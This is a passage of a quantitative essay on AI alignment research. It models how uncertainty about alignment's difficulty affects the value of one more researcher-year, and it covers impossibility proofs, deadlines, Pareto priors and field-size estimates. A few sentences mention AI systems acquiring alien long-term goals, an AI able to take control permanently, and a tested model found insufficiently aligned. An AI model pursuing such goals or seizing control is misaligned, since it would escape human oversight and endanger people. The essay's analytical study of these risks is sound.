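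Yao argues that safe systems have "measure zero" among all possible systems, so a system chosen at random would have zero probability of being safe. But a set with measure zero need not be empty or hard to find. Whole numbers, for example, have measure zero on the number line and are easy to name. Developers also don't choose systems at random, although Yao argues that training for capability tends to push systems away from safety.

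The other is that checking a system's safety is "coNP-complete". For such problems, anyone can quickly confirm a fault once it has been pointed out, but no known method can always quickly confirm that no fault exists. Like Rice's theorem, this concerns the hardest cases. Yao assumes that a safe system must never cause a catastrophe on any input, and that the error society will tolerate approaches zero as systems become more capable.

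Yao concludes that three options remain: limit what AI can do, accept a risk that nobody can eliminate, or develop approaches that don't rely on checking behaviour against a specification. Since the third option means alignment might still be possible, this corresponds to level 9 on the ten-level scale, where a new kind of AI is necessary, and not to level 10, where nothing would work. Yao's proofs deserve some caution, since a computer check of the main theorems was still in progress when the paper appeared.

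Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much communication alignment would take. A human and an AI exchange messages about a task until, with high probability, their estimates of an outcome's value are close. If they begin with different beliefs, the number of messages in Nayebi's method grows in proportion to the number of possible states of the task. A task described by 100 bits has about 10^30 states, and each extra bit doubles the number of states. An earlier result by Scott Aaronson shows that if the two begin with the same beliefs, the number of messages doesn't depend on the number of states.

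Nayebi therefore proves that agreement is possible but may be far too slow because of the number of messages it requires. Researchers might reduce that number by finding a better way to describe the task or by giving the AI beliefs closer to those of the people it works with. Nayebi also identifies conditions under which agreement would be more feasible. This result is a reason to expect a higher D, but not to raise the impossible share.

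### Does success require a guarantee?

These proofs rule out a general method for guaranteeing alignment, or show that such a method would be extremely slow in the worst cases, but none of them rules out a capable aligned system. They support a high probability that alignment is impossible only for someone who thinks alignment requires such a guarantee.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues for demanding standards because alignment research has to show what nobody can make a system do, whereas most AI research shows what a system can do. Alignment research also has to limit the worst outcomes as well as the average ones. On this view, the 0.1% of cases that a system fails are more informative than a score of 99.9%. The paper does not require proof of safety, but treats a claim of safety as a conjecture that has to survive severe tests, as in safety-critical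 engineering. Researchers could meet that standard without a method that works for every program.

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that near-perfect alignment may not be enough. If a system fails once in a million uses and people use it a hundred million times a day, it will fail a hundred times a day. Copies of the system could also spread a failure, and competition might favour systems that behave badly. This is a good argument against relying on a low failure rate when a single failure could be irreversible. It is weaker if people can notice and correct failures before they cause great harm.

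Großmann also discusses Guaranteed Safe AI, a possible way to get useful guarantees. It combines a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that shows how likely the system is to meet the specification. Großmann objects that the guarantees are only as good as the world model, and that having an accurate model of an open and changing environment is a strong assumption. But Großmann accepts that worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify, and that developers may be able to solve narrow alignment problems.

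The same paper raises a different problem for the threshold model. People disagree about values, their values change, and AI systems may help to change them. Systems that are each aligned may also cause harm when they interact. If Großmann is right that safety needs continuous adaptation, there may be no total of D researcher-years that would finish the work. Research could still reduce the danger every year, but 1/(R·w) would not measure by how much. Assigning more probability to alignment being impossible would not answer this objection, because the model would still treat alignment as one problem with one solution.

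Perfect alignment may be impossible, but it may also be unnecessary. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, claim to prove that perfect alignment is impossible for sufficiently general systems, and they recommend a mixture of AI agents with different aims that keep one another in check. They tested the idea in ten ethical debates between language models, which produced 1,029 comments. Openly available models changed their opinions more often than proprietary ones when other participants tried to influence them. The experiment is weak evidence for the remedy because it measured variety of opinion without testing whether variety prevents harm. But the recommendation makes sense only if imperfectly aligned systems can lead to an acceptable outcome, and if they can, we can infer little about the chance of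 success from a proof that perfect alignment is impossible.

Suppose someone accepts all the proofs and thinks there is a 20% chance that alignment requires a general guarantee. Their impossible share is then 20%, and another researcher-year is worth 0.87 in 100,000, a fifth less than the baseline. For these proofs to give them an impossible share of 90%, they would have to be 90% sure that a general guarantee is necessary. Cotton-Barratt uses building a perpetual motion machine as an example of a problem that is probably impossible, where extra work has almost no value. Physical laws rule out every such machine, but none of the proofs about alignment rules out every capable aligned system.

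### Very high estimates of difficulty

Someone can reject the impossibility arguments and still think alignment is out of reach, meaning solvable but only with more work than any plausible field could do in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligent AI would lead to human extinction. Großmann reports that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where they both work, called in 2026 for a stop to AI development "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". The word "until" suggests that the institute considers the problem solvable, so its position fits the out-of-reach share better than the impossible share.

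*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* discusses a worry central to the book's argument, that AI systems may acquire motivations alien to people and that even a small flaw could be disastrous in a system that pursues long-term goals with great power. The essay treats this worry as serious but argues that developers don't need to build such systems. It describes AI of intermediate ability as less worrying and potentially useful for later safety work.

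This is partly a disagreement about what D measures. Building a system that could safely pursue its goals without limit might take far more work than building a moderately capable one that stays within narrow bounds. Two people who agree about every technical fact could therefore give estimates of D that differ by orders of magnitude, because they have different systems in mind.

Pessimists seldom state their estimates in researcher-years, so the most useful figure is still the 3.5 million person-years that *How hard a problem is alignment?* gave for rocketry up to the end of Apollo. Using it as the upper bound on difficulty only slightly lowers the baseline chance of success, from 50% to 44%, and the value of another researcher-year, from 1.09 to 0.96 in 100,000.

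Using 3.5 million as a best guess makes much more difference. With a normal prior centred there and a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, a field of 10,000 researcher-years has a 10% chance of success, and one more researcher-year raises that chance by 0.39 in 100,000. With a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the chance falls to about 0.5%, and the extra year adds 0.07 in 100,000. An estimate based on comparing alignment to Apollo therefore also depends on how confident one is in the comparison.

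Michael Dickens (2026), in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, compares alignment with other fields by effort rather than difficulty. Apollo's engineers worked out minute details, ran many simulations and planned for remote possibilities. Dickens sees nothing like this in alignment work. He says AI capabilities receive more than 100 times as much investment as safety, and companies drop commitments when they become hard to keep. Cryptographers, by contrast, usually spend two to five years trying to break a new algorithm before anyone relies on it. Dickens thinks that if alignment succeeds, it will be because of luck. In a comment, he guesses an 80% chance of human extinction if developers build superintelligence with anything like current techniques.

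Suppose, for simplicity, that this means a 20% chance of solving alignment in time. It could reflect a belief that alignment is very hard or a belief that little useful work is being done, and these have different consequences:

| Reason for the 20% chance | Range of difficulty | Useful effort R | Gain from one more useful researcher-year | Chance of success with 100 times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
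| Alignment is very hard | 100 to 10^12 | 10,000 | 0.43 in 100,000 | 40% |
| The field does little useful work | 100 to 1,000,000 | 630 | 17.2 in 100,000 | 70% |

The same 20% chance leads to values that differ by a factor of 40. Most of Dickens's complaints are about the effort, so his pessimism could be a strong argument for joining the field, but only for people whose work would be better than the work he criticises. If only 630 of a field's 10,000 people-years are useful and a newcomer is no more productive than the rest, a year of the newcomer's time adds 1.09 in 100,000, the same as in the baseline.

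### How much work could a field do?

Deciding which difficulties are within reach requires a ceiling on R, and large past projects give a rough one. The Apollo figure of 3.5 million person-years equals 350,000 people working for ten years. This is a generous ceiling for a research field, since much of that work was presumably engineering and manufacturing. A field on course for 10,000 researcher-years would have to become 350 times larger to reach it, which is more than eight doublings.

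A programme ten times as large would supply 35 million researcher-years, the work of 1.75 million people for twenty years. If the range of difficulty runs from 100 to a billion, the two ceilings divide the probability as follows:

| Ceiling (researcher-years) | Chance of success if the field reaches it | Out-of-reach share |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 65% | 35% |
| 35 million | 79% | 21% |

AI systems that do alignment research could raise the ceiling on the effort a field can supply far above either figure. A tenfold error in the ceiling moves 14% of the probability between the two categories, which matters to anyone planning a programme on that scale. But with either ceiling, one more researcher in a field of 10,000 researcher-years adds 0.62 in 100,000 to the probability of solving alignment.

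### Deadlines and earlier solutions

The ceiling depends on both the number of people and the time available. A field of 1,000 researchers would need 3,500 years to do 3.5 million researcher-years of work. Calling alignment out of reach therefore assumes a deadline, usually the arrival of AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe if nobody has aligned it. finm confirmed in a comment that solving a problem in his model means solving it by some date or before some event.

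Cotton-Barratt expects that, without a deadline, people will probably solve any solvable research problem eventually, so extra work mainly brings the solution forward. If the field is doing 1,000 researcher-years of work a year when it reaches D, one extra researcher-year makes the solution arrive a thousandth of a year earlier, or about 8.8 hours.

The following table assumes that the field has already done 10,000 researcher-years of work and now does 1,000 a year. It compares a field that stays the same size with one that grows continuously at 10% a year:

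| Difficulty D (researcher-years) | Constant field: years to solution | Constant field: time gained | Growing field: years to solution | Growing field: time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90 | 8.8 hours | 23 | 53 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 990 | 8.8 hours | 46 | 5 minutes |
| 1 billion | about 1 million | 8.8 hours | 115 | 0.3 seconds |
| Impossible | never | none | never | none |

If there is no fixed deadline, the far tail of the difficulty range affects the value of adding even one researcher. With a deadline, a field of 10,000 has no more hope of solving a problem that needs a billion researcher-years than of solving an impossible one. Without a deadline, work on the solvable problem still brings the solution forward. This benefit becomes very small if the field keeps growing, because a larger field does much more work each year. In the table's extreme case, the growing field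 would have 100 million researchers by the end, so its growth would have to slow long before then.

Cotton-Barratt's formula for the value of earlier solutions includes the probability p that the problem is ever solved, which has the same effect as removing the share of probability assigned to the problem being impossible. He warns that the log-uniform prior may be badly wrong for problems that are solvable but certainly not soon, such as sending people to other stars, because present effort lies outside the plausible range of effort needed. If a problem is plausibly solvable and might be easy, he thinks uncertainty about the upper bound of that range will rarely change the result by more than a factor of ten.

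The speed-up calculation does not suit every problem. Cotton-Barratt gives the exception of a cipher that someone wants to break only to read one message. The first AI system able to take control permanently might be a similar case. A solution found a year later would be worthless, so extra work would have value only if it made the difference between solving the problem before the deadline and missing it.

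Nobody knows when the deadline is. Suppose there is a fixed chance each year that it arrives, and the field stays at 1,000 researchers. An extra researcher-year brings the solution forward by 8.8 hours, so it changes the outcome only if the deadline falls within those hours. If D is 20,000 and the yearly chance is 5%, the probability of this is 3.0 in 100,000. If D is 100,000, it is only 0.05 in 100,000, because the deadline will almost certainly have come first. With a yearly chance of 1%, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.40 in 100,000. Someone who thinks powerful AI may be a long way off should therefore give more weight to the harder versions of alignment than someone who expects it soon.

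The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal to stop AI development until alignment is solved would remove the deadline. Researchers could then solve problems that were too hard to solve in time, but the harder alignment was, the longer the halt would have to last. If alignment were impossible, the halt would never end. If it needed 1,000,000 researcher-years and 10,000 were already complete, the halt would last 990 years with 1,000 researchers, but less than six with 175,000.

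## What does the failure to solve alignment so far change?

A difficulty prior describes beliefs before any work begins, but people have already worked on alignment for years without solving it. The effort spent so far, z, is part of R, the total effort the field will have spent by the time the world needs a solution. If people would have noticed a solution, its absence shows that the difficulty D is larger than z.

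Cotton-Barratt takes account of this by cutting off the part of the prior below z and scaling up the rest until it adds up to one again. With a log-uniform prior, the remaining box runs from z to U, so its width is ln(U/z) and

P(solved by R, given failure up to z) = ln(R/z) / ln(U/z)

Marginal value = 1 / (R·ln(U/z))

The lower bound L no longer matters, and for a given z the width of the range depends only on the upper bound. Suppose one person starts with a range from 1 to 1,000,000 researcher-years and another with the baseline range from 100 to 1,000,000. With R at 10,000, the first values another researcher-year at 0.72 in 100,000 and the second at 1.09 in 100,000. Once they learn that 1,000 researcher-years were not enough, both have a range from 1,000 to 1,000,000 and value another researcher-year at 1.45 in 100,000.

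For the person with the baseline range, the chance of success falls from 50% to 33% at the same time. The failure rules out values of D between 100 and 1,000, which had 25% of the probability, so the remaining probabilities are all multiplied by four thirds. Half of the field's original chance of success was in that range, and the other half grows from 25% to 33%. The probability that D lies just above 10,000 was outside that range, so it grows by a third.

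The next table shows the effect of larger amounts of failed work, with R still at 10,000:

| Effort already spent without success, z | Chance of success by R | Gain from one more researcher-year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.09 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 33% | 1.45 in 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 21% | 1.72 in 100,000 |
| 5,000 | 13% | 1.89 in 100,000 |
| 9,000 | 2% | 2.12 in 100,000 |

Past failure can therefore double the baseline value at most, and it does so only when the field has almost run out of time.

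Past failure, like a default share, doesn't change the share of the remaining risk that an extra researcher-year removes. With z at 1,000, the risk rises from 50% to 67% and the gain from 1.09 to 1.45 in 100,000, so an extra researcher-year still removes 2.17 parts in 100,000 of the remaining risk. A funder comparing research with a campaign that removes a fixed share of the remaining risk can therefore ignore the failure so far.

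### Searching a desk

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, analyse a similar problem. An assistant puts a letter in one of a desk's eight drawers 80% of the time and leaves it somewhere else 20% of the time. Someone opens the drawers one by one. After i empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the next one is 0.8/(8 − 0.8i):

| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the next drawer | Chance that it is in the desk at all |
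|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 80% |
| 1 | 11% | 78% |
| 4 | 17% | 67% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Each empty drawer makes it more likely that the letter is not in any of them, but also leaves fewer drawers where it could be. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students this problem and a matching one about waiting for a late bus. *Hope Function*, a post introducing a transcript of the paper, notes how hard the participants found it to reach the right answer.

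The baseline prior divides the possible difficulty of alignment into four equally likely ranges, each spanning a factor of ten, and a field of 10,000 researcher-years can cover the first two. Its chance of success is two in four at the start and falls to one in three once the first range has been ruled out. The chance that the difficulty lies in the third range, just beyond the field's reach, rises from one in four to one in three. An extra researcher-year lets the field cover a little of that third range.

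### When alignment may be impossible

No amount of failure rules out the possibility that alignment is impossible, so the probability of that case grows. Suppose it starts at 10%. The chance of failing for 1,000 researcher-years is then 10% plus three quarters of the other 90%, or 77.5%. After that failure, the probability that alignment is impossible rises to 0.10/0.775, or about 13%. The chance of success by R falls from 45% to 29%, but one more researcher-year now raises that chance by 1.26 in 100,000, compared with 0.98 in 100,000 before the update.

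The failure to solve alignment with the amount of research done so far is weak evidence that it is impossible. The probability that it is impossible would reach 60% only after 500,000 researcher-years without success, when the field had covered most of the assumed range of difficulty.

The lower bound also matters slightly again. Someone whose range starts at 1 instead of 100 expected success sooner, so they are more surprised by the failure. Their probability that alignment is impossible rises from 10% to 18%, and they value another researcher-year at 1.18 in 100,000. It is simpler to estimate that probability directly from what people know today, then multiply 1.45 in 100,000 by the chance that alignment is possible.

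### The next year of work and an extra year of work

Cotton-Barratt's essay gives the chance that the next unit of work after z solves the problem:

1 / (z·ln(U/z))

With z at 1,000, this is 14.5 in 100,000, ten times the marginal value. But a newcomer's extra year helps only if D lies just above R. If D were 1,001, the field would pass it long before the deadline even without the newcomer. Using z in place of R therefore overestimates the value of joining the field by a factor of R/z.

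People often know more about a problem than that it hasn't been solved yet. Cotton-Barratt observes that nobody expects an extra $100 to solve fusion today, because researchers can see that the solution isn't that close. If alignment researchers could see that at least another 1,000 researcher-years remained, the cut would move from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years. The value of one more researcher-year would rise from 1.45 to 1.61 in 100,000, and the chance of success would fall from 33% to 26%.

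Unsuccessful work can also be evidence that alignment is harder than ruling out the lowest difficulties alone would imply. One commenter on Kwa's post, *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, suggested that a lack of substantial progress is also evidence of intractability. If researchers had tried every promising approach and learned nothing from any of them, they would have reason to shift probability towards the top of the range as well as to rule out the bottom.

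### The Pareto distribution

Cotton-Barratt's model for complete ignorance has no upper bound. It starts with a power law, with the density of D proportional to 1/D^(1+α) for some positive number α. Changing the units only multiplies the density by a constant, so the ratio between any two probabilities stays the same and the prior has no built-in scale.

Before any work, this density has an infinite total, because it rises so steeply near zero. Failure up to z removes that end, and what remains is a proper distribution called a Pareto distribution:

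P(D > x) = (z/x)^α

Chance that the next unit of work succeeds = α/z

Jaynes's prior, c/D, is the case α = 0, and its integral is still infinite after accounting for the failure so far. We therefore cannot use the invariance argument to choose α, and Cotton-Barratt sees no obvious way to derive α from first principles.

The Pareto and log-uniform models give the next unit of work the same chance of success if

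α = 1 / ln(U/z)

With z = 1,000 and U = 1,000,000, α is 0.145. Under the matching Pareto distribution, the probability that D exceeds U is always 1/e, or about 37%. So choosing α is another way of choosing an upper bound, except that D has a 37% chance of exceeding it. Cotton-Barratt thinks people may find it easier to judge the width of a range than a value of α.

Here are the results for several values of α, with z at 1,000 and R at 10,000:

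| α | Matching upper bound U | Median difficulty | Chance of success by R | Gain from one more researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,700 | 2,000 | 90% | 1.00 in 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 7,400 | 4,000 | 68% | 1.58 in 100,000 |
| 0.145 | 1 million | 120,000 | 28% | 1.04 in 100,000 |
| 0.072 | 1 billion | 14 million | 15% | 0.61 in 100,000 |

The last column is (α/R)·(z/R)^α. For the baseline upper bound, it gives 1.04 in 100,000 instead of 1.45, because the two models match for the next unit of work but differ for work at R. The chance of success depends heavily on α, but the value of another researcher-year changes by less than a factor of three across the table. This is because success is likely without the newcomer when α is high, and failure is likely even with their help when α is low.

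Some arguments do produce a particular α. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, studies why things that have lasted a long time often go on to last much longer. He supposes that something has a constant chance k of ending in each unit of time, and that k is unknown and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum K. Averaged over k, the chance of lasting beyond time t is

(1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

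which approaches 1/(Kt) as t grows. This is a Pareto tail with α = 1. The thing itself does not become any more durable, but each unit of time that it survives is evidence against the higher values of k.

An unsolved research problem could follow the same pattern, with researcher-years in place of time and a solution as the ending. The solution would then arrive by chance rather than after a fixed amount of work. If α = 1, there is a 50% chance that alignment needs less than twice the work it has already received in total, and a 90% chance that it needs less than ten times as much. These figures are optimistic because they come from spreading belief evenly over the solution rate k, up to a maximum K. This gives 90% of the probability to rates above K/10 and so treats very hard problems as unlikely. A density proportional to k^(α−1) gives a tail with exponent α instead, and a small α puts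 much more probability on rates close to zero. Ord notes that the power law lasts only if k can be arbitrarily close to zero.

Cotton-Barratt took the Pareto model from *Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013), which uses it to model when researchers will have a clear path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Fallenstein and Mennen justify the model by dimensional analysis, by its connection to a family known as stable distributions, and by an unknown constant rate like Ord's. *New Paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes their conclusion that a Pareto distribution favours short-term strategies more than a less skewed distribution with the same median does.

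A skeptical reader of Cotton-Barratt's essay asked whether the difficulties of any set of solved problems had ever followed a Pareto distribution. Mathematics may be an example. Kwa cites evidence that mathematicians prove a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year, while the number of mathematicians grows roughly exponentially. If they prove a fraction h each year and total effort grows at a rate g, the share still open after total effort E is proportional to E^(−h/g), which is a Pareto tail with α = h/g. For example, if they proved 1% a year while effort grew by 4%, α would be about 0.25.

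This only partly answers the objection. It uses the effort spent on all of mathematics rather than on each conjecture, and mathematicians tend to state conjectures that they think someone could prove. Cotton-Barratt himself has doubts about the model's implications, because a Pareto distribution leaves no room for impossible problems and always allows a real chance that the next piece of work will succeed.

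### Would anyone have noticed a solution?

Mathematicians can check a proof, so they know which conjectures remain open. AGI would also be easy to recognise. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* updates on the fact that nobody had built it by the end of 2020, despite years of work by many researchers with growing computing power. Cotton-Barratt's cut requires that people would have recognised success too, and finm also assumes that research problems of this kind are clearly either solved or not.

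Alignment may not be like this. One of Kwa's commenters pointed out that nobody has yet stated the problem rigorously, and that years of work have produced no consensus on a solution. Even if existing methods were enough to align much more capable systems, researchers might not find out until they had built those systems and tested the methods on them.

Let q be the probability that people would know by now if the work already done were enough, and let F be the prior probability that D is no larger than z. Then

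Marginal value = 1 / (R·w·(1 − q·F))

In the baseline with z = 1,000, F is 25%:

| Chance that a solution would have been noticed, q | Chance that past work is already enough | Chance of success by R | Gain from one more researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 50% | 1.09 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 23% | 49% | 1.11 in 100,000 |
| 50% | 14% | 43% | 1.24 in 100,000 |
| 100% | 0% | 33% | 1.45 in 100,000 |

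If success is unobservable, the original prior is unchanged and the lower bound still matters. If success is fully observable, the cut also removes any probability assigned to alignment being solved by default, since a problem that needed no work would already be solved. Anyone who still thinks alignment might be solved by default, or that current methods might be enough, is therefore assuming that q is below 100%.

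Part of the disagreement is about what D measures. It could mean the work needed to find a solution and test it well enough for people to rely on it. A solution could then hardly go unnoticed, so the full cut would apply. But developers might use untested methods that happen to work, which this definition would count as a failure. To estimate the chance that things go well, it makes more sense to count any method that works. On that definition, q is probably well below 100% because, as Hubinger argues, researchers have hardly tested their methods on systems more capable than the people supervising them.

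Bad behaviour in current models is better evidence than the absence of an agreed solution. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra showed that the company had not done enough to align it. However, the company may have applied known methods badly, in which case existing research might already be enough to align the model.

### How much work has the field done?

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time researchers worked on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. Another 500 people worked on policy and other non-technical questions. The author listed 70 technical organisations and guessed the size of each from its website, its staff's LinkedIn profiles and its publications. The best-fitting curve for the technical total grows by 21% a year.

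These are headcounts for single years, so z is their sum. A curve that starts in 2010, grows by 21% a year and reaches 604 in 2025 adds up to about 3,300 researcher-years by the end of 2025. On the same curve, the total passed 1,000 researcher-years around 2020, so the z used in the examples above is several years out of date. If growth continued at the same rate, the total was about 3,900 by October 2026.

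The estimates for the early years are too high because the author assumed that every organisation had its present size from the year it began. One commenter thought that at most 30 people were doing this kind of research in 2015, and the author agreed that the estimate of about 50 was too high. Halving the estimate for every year before 2020 would lower the total by only about 470 researcher-years.

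Undercounting could matter more. Another commenter noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the true number might now be 50–100% higher than the estimate. Doubling the whole series would bring z to 6,600. The author acknowledged that the count might miss many people at AI companies who work on safety only some of the time. But the count may also include work that contributes little to alignment, since technical AI safety covers jailbreaks and other faults in current products.

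Other estimates vary widely. In 2022, one of Kwa's commenters estimated 100,000 hours, or about 50 researcher-years, based on 20 researchers working 20 hours a week for five years, but noted that the field had since grown much larger. *How hard a problem is alignment?* put the total at 3,600 to 27,000 researcher-years in 2026.

The largest uncertainty is how much general machine-learning research to include. Work on making models more reliable, or on understanding their internal workings, has ordinary scientific and commercial uses and may also help with alignment. But some alignment researchers expect people working on other problems to contribute little to the hardest parts of alignment. Suppose 100,000 people have each worked on machine learning for ten years, or 1,000,000 researcher-years in total. If each of those years is worth 1% of a year of dedicated alignment research, they add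 10,000 to z.

In the following table, the work counted triples before the world needs a solution, and the prior is the baseline range:

| Work counted | z | R | Gain from one more researcher-year if success is unobservable | Gain if success is observable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated researchers | 3,300 | 9,900 | 1.10 in 100,000 | 1.77 in 100,000 |
| Twice as many dedicated researchers | 6,600 | 19,800 | 0.55 in 100,000 | 1.01 in 100,000 |
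| Dedicated researchers, and general work at 0.1% | 4,300 | 12,900 | 0.84 in 100,000 | 1.42 in 100,000 |
| Dedicated researchers, and general work at 1% | 13,300 | 39,900 | 0.27 in 100,000 | 0.58 in 100,000 |
| Dedicated researchers, and general work at 10% | 103,300 | 309,900 | 0.035 in 100,000 | 0.14 in 100,000 |

Counting more past work raises the value of another researcher-year if R stays the same, but here R also grows, so the value falls. If general work counts at 1%, a dedicated researcher-year is worth about a third as much as when only dedicated work counts, even if success is observable. If general work counted in full, z would exceed the baseline's upper bound, and an observable failure to solve alignment so far would rule out the whole range.

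z, R and the bounds have to include the same kinds of work. If an analyst added the 10,000 researcher-years of general work to z but left R at 10,000, the work already done would exceed all the work the field would ever do, and the formula would give a negative chance of success.

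## Which published conclusions survive a change of prior?

Published calculations about alignment work usually assume one view of how hard alignment is. We can test their conclusions by changing only the difficulty prior.

### The value of a career

The 2022 post about the value of careers in AI safety has a table whose columns run from sceptical to confident views about AI and the long-term future. Its author estimated a 10% chance that AI would outperform skilled people at most economically useful tasks within ten years, and a 50% chance within fifty. The post concludes that a safety career looks enormously valuable unless someone holds several confident beliefs at once, such as that the field will be well staffed, that its work will almost certainly fail, and that humanity will soon die out anyway.

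In the columns where safety work plausibly matters, dividing the 10% chance of averting disaster among 1,000 researchers gives each 1 in 10,000. If each works for ten years, R is 10,000 researcher-years, and each researcher-year gets 1 in 100,000.

The author deliberately chose an average because a few researchers probably do most of the useful work. Newcomers don't know whether they will be among those few, so their expected contribution is the mean, not the much lower median. This is a sound reason to average over people, but it doesn't establish how much one more person would add. A commenter objected that the marginal contribution is smaller than the average.

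The author accepted this and added a correction to the spreadsheet. It asks what would happen if the field were half as large, uses the answer to set how quickly an exponential curve declines, and measures the area under the curve for one additional researcher. Suppose the area up to the present headcount is the field's whole impact, and half the field would keep a fraction q of it. Then

Marginal / average = u / (e^u − 1), where u = 2·ln(q/(1 − q))

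A newcomer adds 27% of the average researcher's impact if half the field would keep 75% of the total impact, and 5% if half the field would keep 90%.

The log-uniform prior gives a different correction. Dividing its marginal value by the average contribution per researcher-year leaves

Marginal / average = 1 / ln(R/L)

The width of the assumed range and the middle share both cancel out of the ratio of marginal to average value. In the baseline, this ratio is 22%. Halving the baseline field would keep 85% of its chance of success, but an exponential curve fitted to that figure gives a ratio of only 11%. The two methods therefore give the same effect for halving the field, but their estimates of the value of one more researcher differ by a factor of two.

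The next table keeps the post's 10% chance of success at R = 10,000 and changes the prior. No row has a default share, because the 10% is already conditional on alignment not being solved by default.

| Prior | Gain from one more researcher-year |
|---|---|
| None (10% divided by 10,000) | 1.00 in 100,000 |
| Narrow: 6,300 to 630,000 | 2.17 in 100,000 |
| Baseline width: 4,000 to 40 million | 1.09 in 100,000 |
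| Wide: 1,600 to 160 billion | 0.54 in 100,000 |
| Normal: median 800,000, standard deviation 1.48 orders of magnitude | 0.51 in 100,000 |
| Three-part: 80% impossible, the rest from 100 to 1,000,000 | 0.22 in 100,000 |

With the narrow range and the baseline width, one more researcher-year adds more than the average researcher-year, so the commenter's correction has the wrong sign. This happens whenever R is less than 2.7 times the lower bound. With the baseline width, halving the field would cut the chance of success from 10% to 2.5%. Most of the field's work went into reaching the lower bound, and the extra year comes after that.

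But those two rows depend on a sharp lower bound just below R, and nobody knows where such a bound would be. With a normal prior and a 10% chance of success, the marginal value is below the average whenever the standard deviation exceeds 0.76 orders of magnitude. Every normal prior that passes Cotton-Barratt's 30% test has a standard deviation of at least 1.3, so the commenter is right about anyone whose uncertainty is broad and smooth.

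The commenter preferred to assume that each doubling of effort cuts the risk by 5–10%, and expected results similar to the original table but a bit smaller. Starting from a remaining risk of 90%, this assumption gives between 0.67 and 1.37 in 100,000, a range that includes the original figure.

Another commenter doubted that anyone could write down how talent turns into results. Someone might think the present field has almost no chance but that the right group of a hundred times as many people would succeed. A fixed 5–10% cut in risk per doubling fits that view poorly because seven doublings, or 128 times as many people, would remove only 30–52% of the risk. The log-uniform prior can come closer. With the table's baseline width, seven doublings raise the chance of success from 10% to 63%.

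The post's main conclusion holds under all these changes. For a failure that would kill a billion people, ten years of work would save between about 22,000 and 217,000 lives in expectation, before allowing for the chance that dangerous AI never arrives or that alignment is solved by default. To cut the lowest figure a thousandfold by changing the prior, a sceptic would have to be nearly certain that extra research can't change the outcome, and the post says that a sceptic needs this sort of confidence.

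The table does not show that alignment is the best career. A commenter observed that much of the estimated value comes from the enormous value of the long-term future, and that biosecurity or AI policy might look just as valuable by the same method. The author agreed and had not compared them. The table also assumes that research helps, which changing the difficulty prior cannot test. Another commenter listed ways research could do harm, such as giving decision-makers a false sense of safety or drawing people into building more capable AI.

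### Preparing for AI that comes early

Comparing the value of two kinds of alignment work takes less information than estimating the value of either alone, because any factor they share cancels out. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared work that would help if human-level AI arrived within twenty years with work that would help if it arrived in the fifty years after that. He thought the early case was less likely, but it would leave less time for research, so each additional piece of research would count for more.

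His direct-value model multiplies three ratios. One is the probability of early AI relative to later AI. Another is how relevant present work would be in each case, since researchers can better foresee what systems built soon will need. The last is how much more work the field would do before later AI. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford supplied estimates:

| Ratio | Median | Lowest and highest |
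|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to later | 0.22 | 0.17 and 1.7 |
| Relevance of present work, early to later | 1.5 | 0.5 and 3 |
| Total work by the time AI arrives, later to early | 10 | 1.4 and 30 |
| Work already done, later to early | 3 | 1 and 10 |

The first three medians multiply to 3.3, so extra work on the early case is about three times as valuable. The fourth ratio belongs to a separate growth model.

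Cotton-Barratt assumed that the marginal value is proportional to 1/R. If the field would reach 1,000 researcher-years before early AI and 10,000 before later AI, the marginal values are m/(1,000·w) and m/(10,000·w). Their ratio is 10 for any width and any default or impossible share, as long as the same prior applies to both cases and both totals lie in its flat range. Other priors change the result as follows:

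| Prior | Marginal value at 1,000 divided by that at 10,000 | Value of early work relative to later work |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, both totals in range | 10 | 3.3 |
| Normal, matched to the baseline's quartiles | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| Cauchy, matched to the baseline's quartiles | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| Normal, same spread, median 1,000,000 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Normal, median 100,000, standard deviation 0.5 orders of magnitude | 0.025 | 0.008 |
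| Log-uniform, lower bound between 1,000 and 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

With the matched normal prior, early work is worth slightly less because 1,000 researcher-years is further from the median difficulty than 10,000 is. If the median rises and the spread stays the same, early work keeps its advantage until the median reaches about 1.3 million researcher-years. A narrow prior or a high minimum difficulty can remove the advantage, since a field with only 1,000 researcher-years would then have almost no chance of success.

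The prior might also differ between the two cases. Cotton-Barratt included this possibility in the report's appendix but left it out of the simpler model because he expected it to matter little. Even if one problem's difficulty ranged over six orders of magnitude and the other's over three, this difference would change the ratio by only a factor of two.

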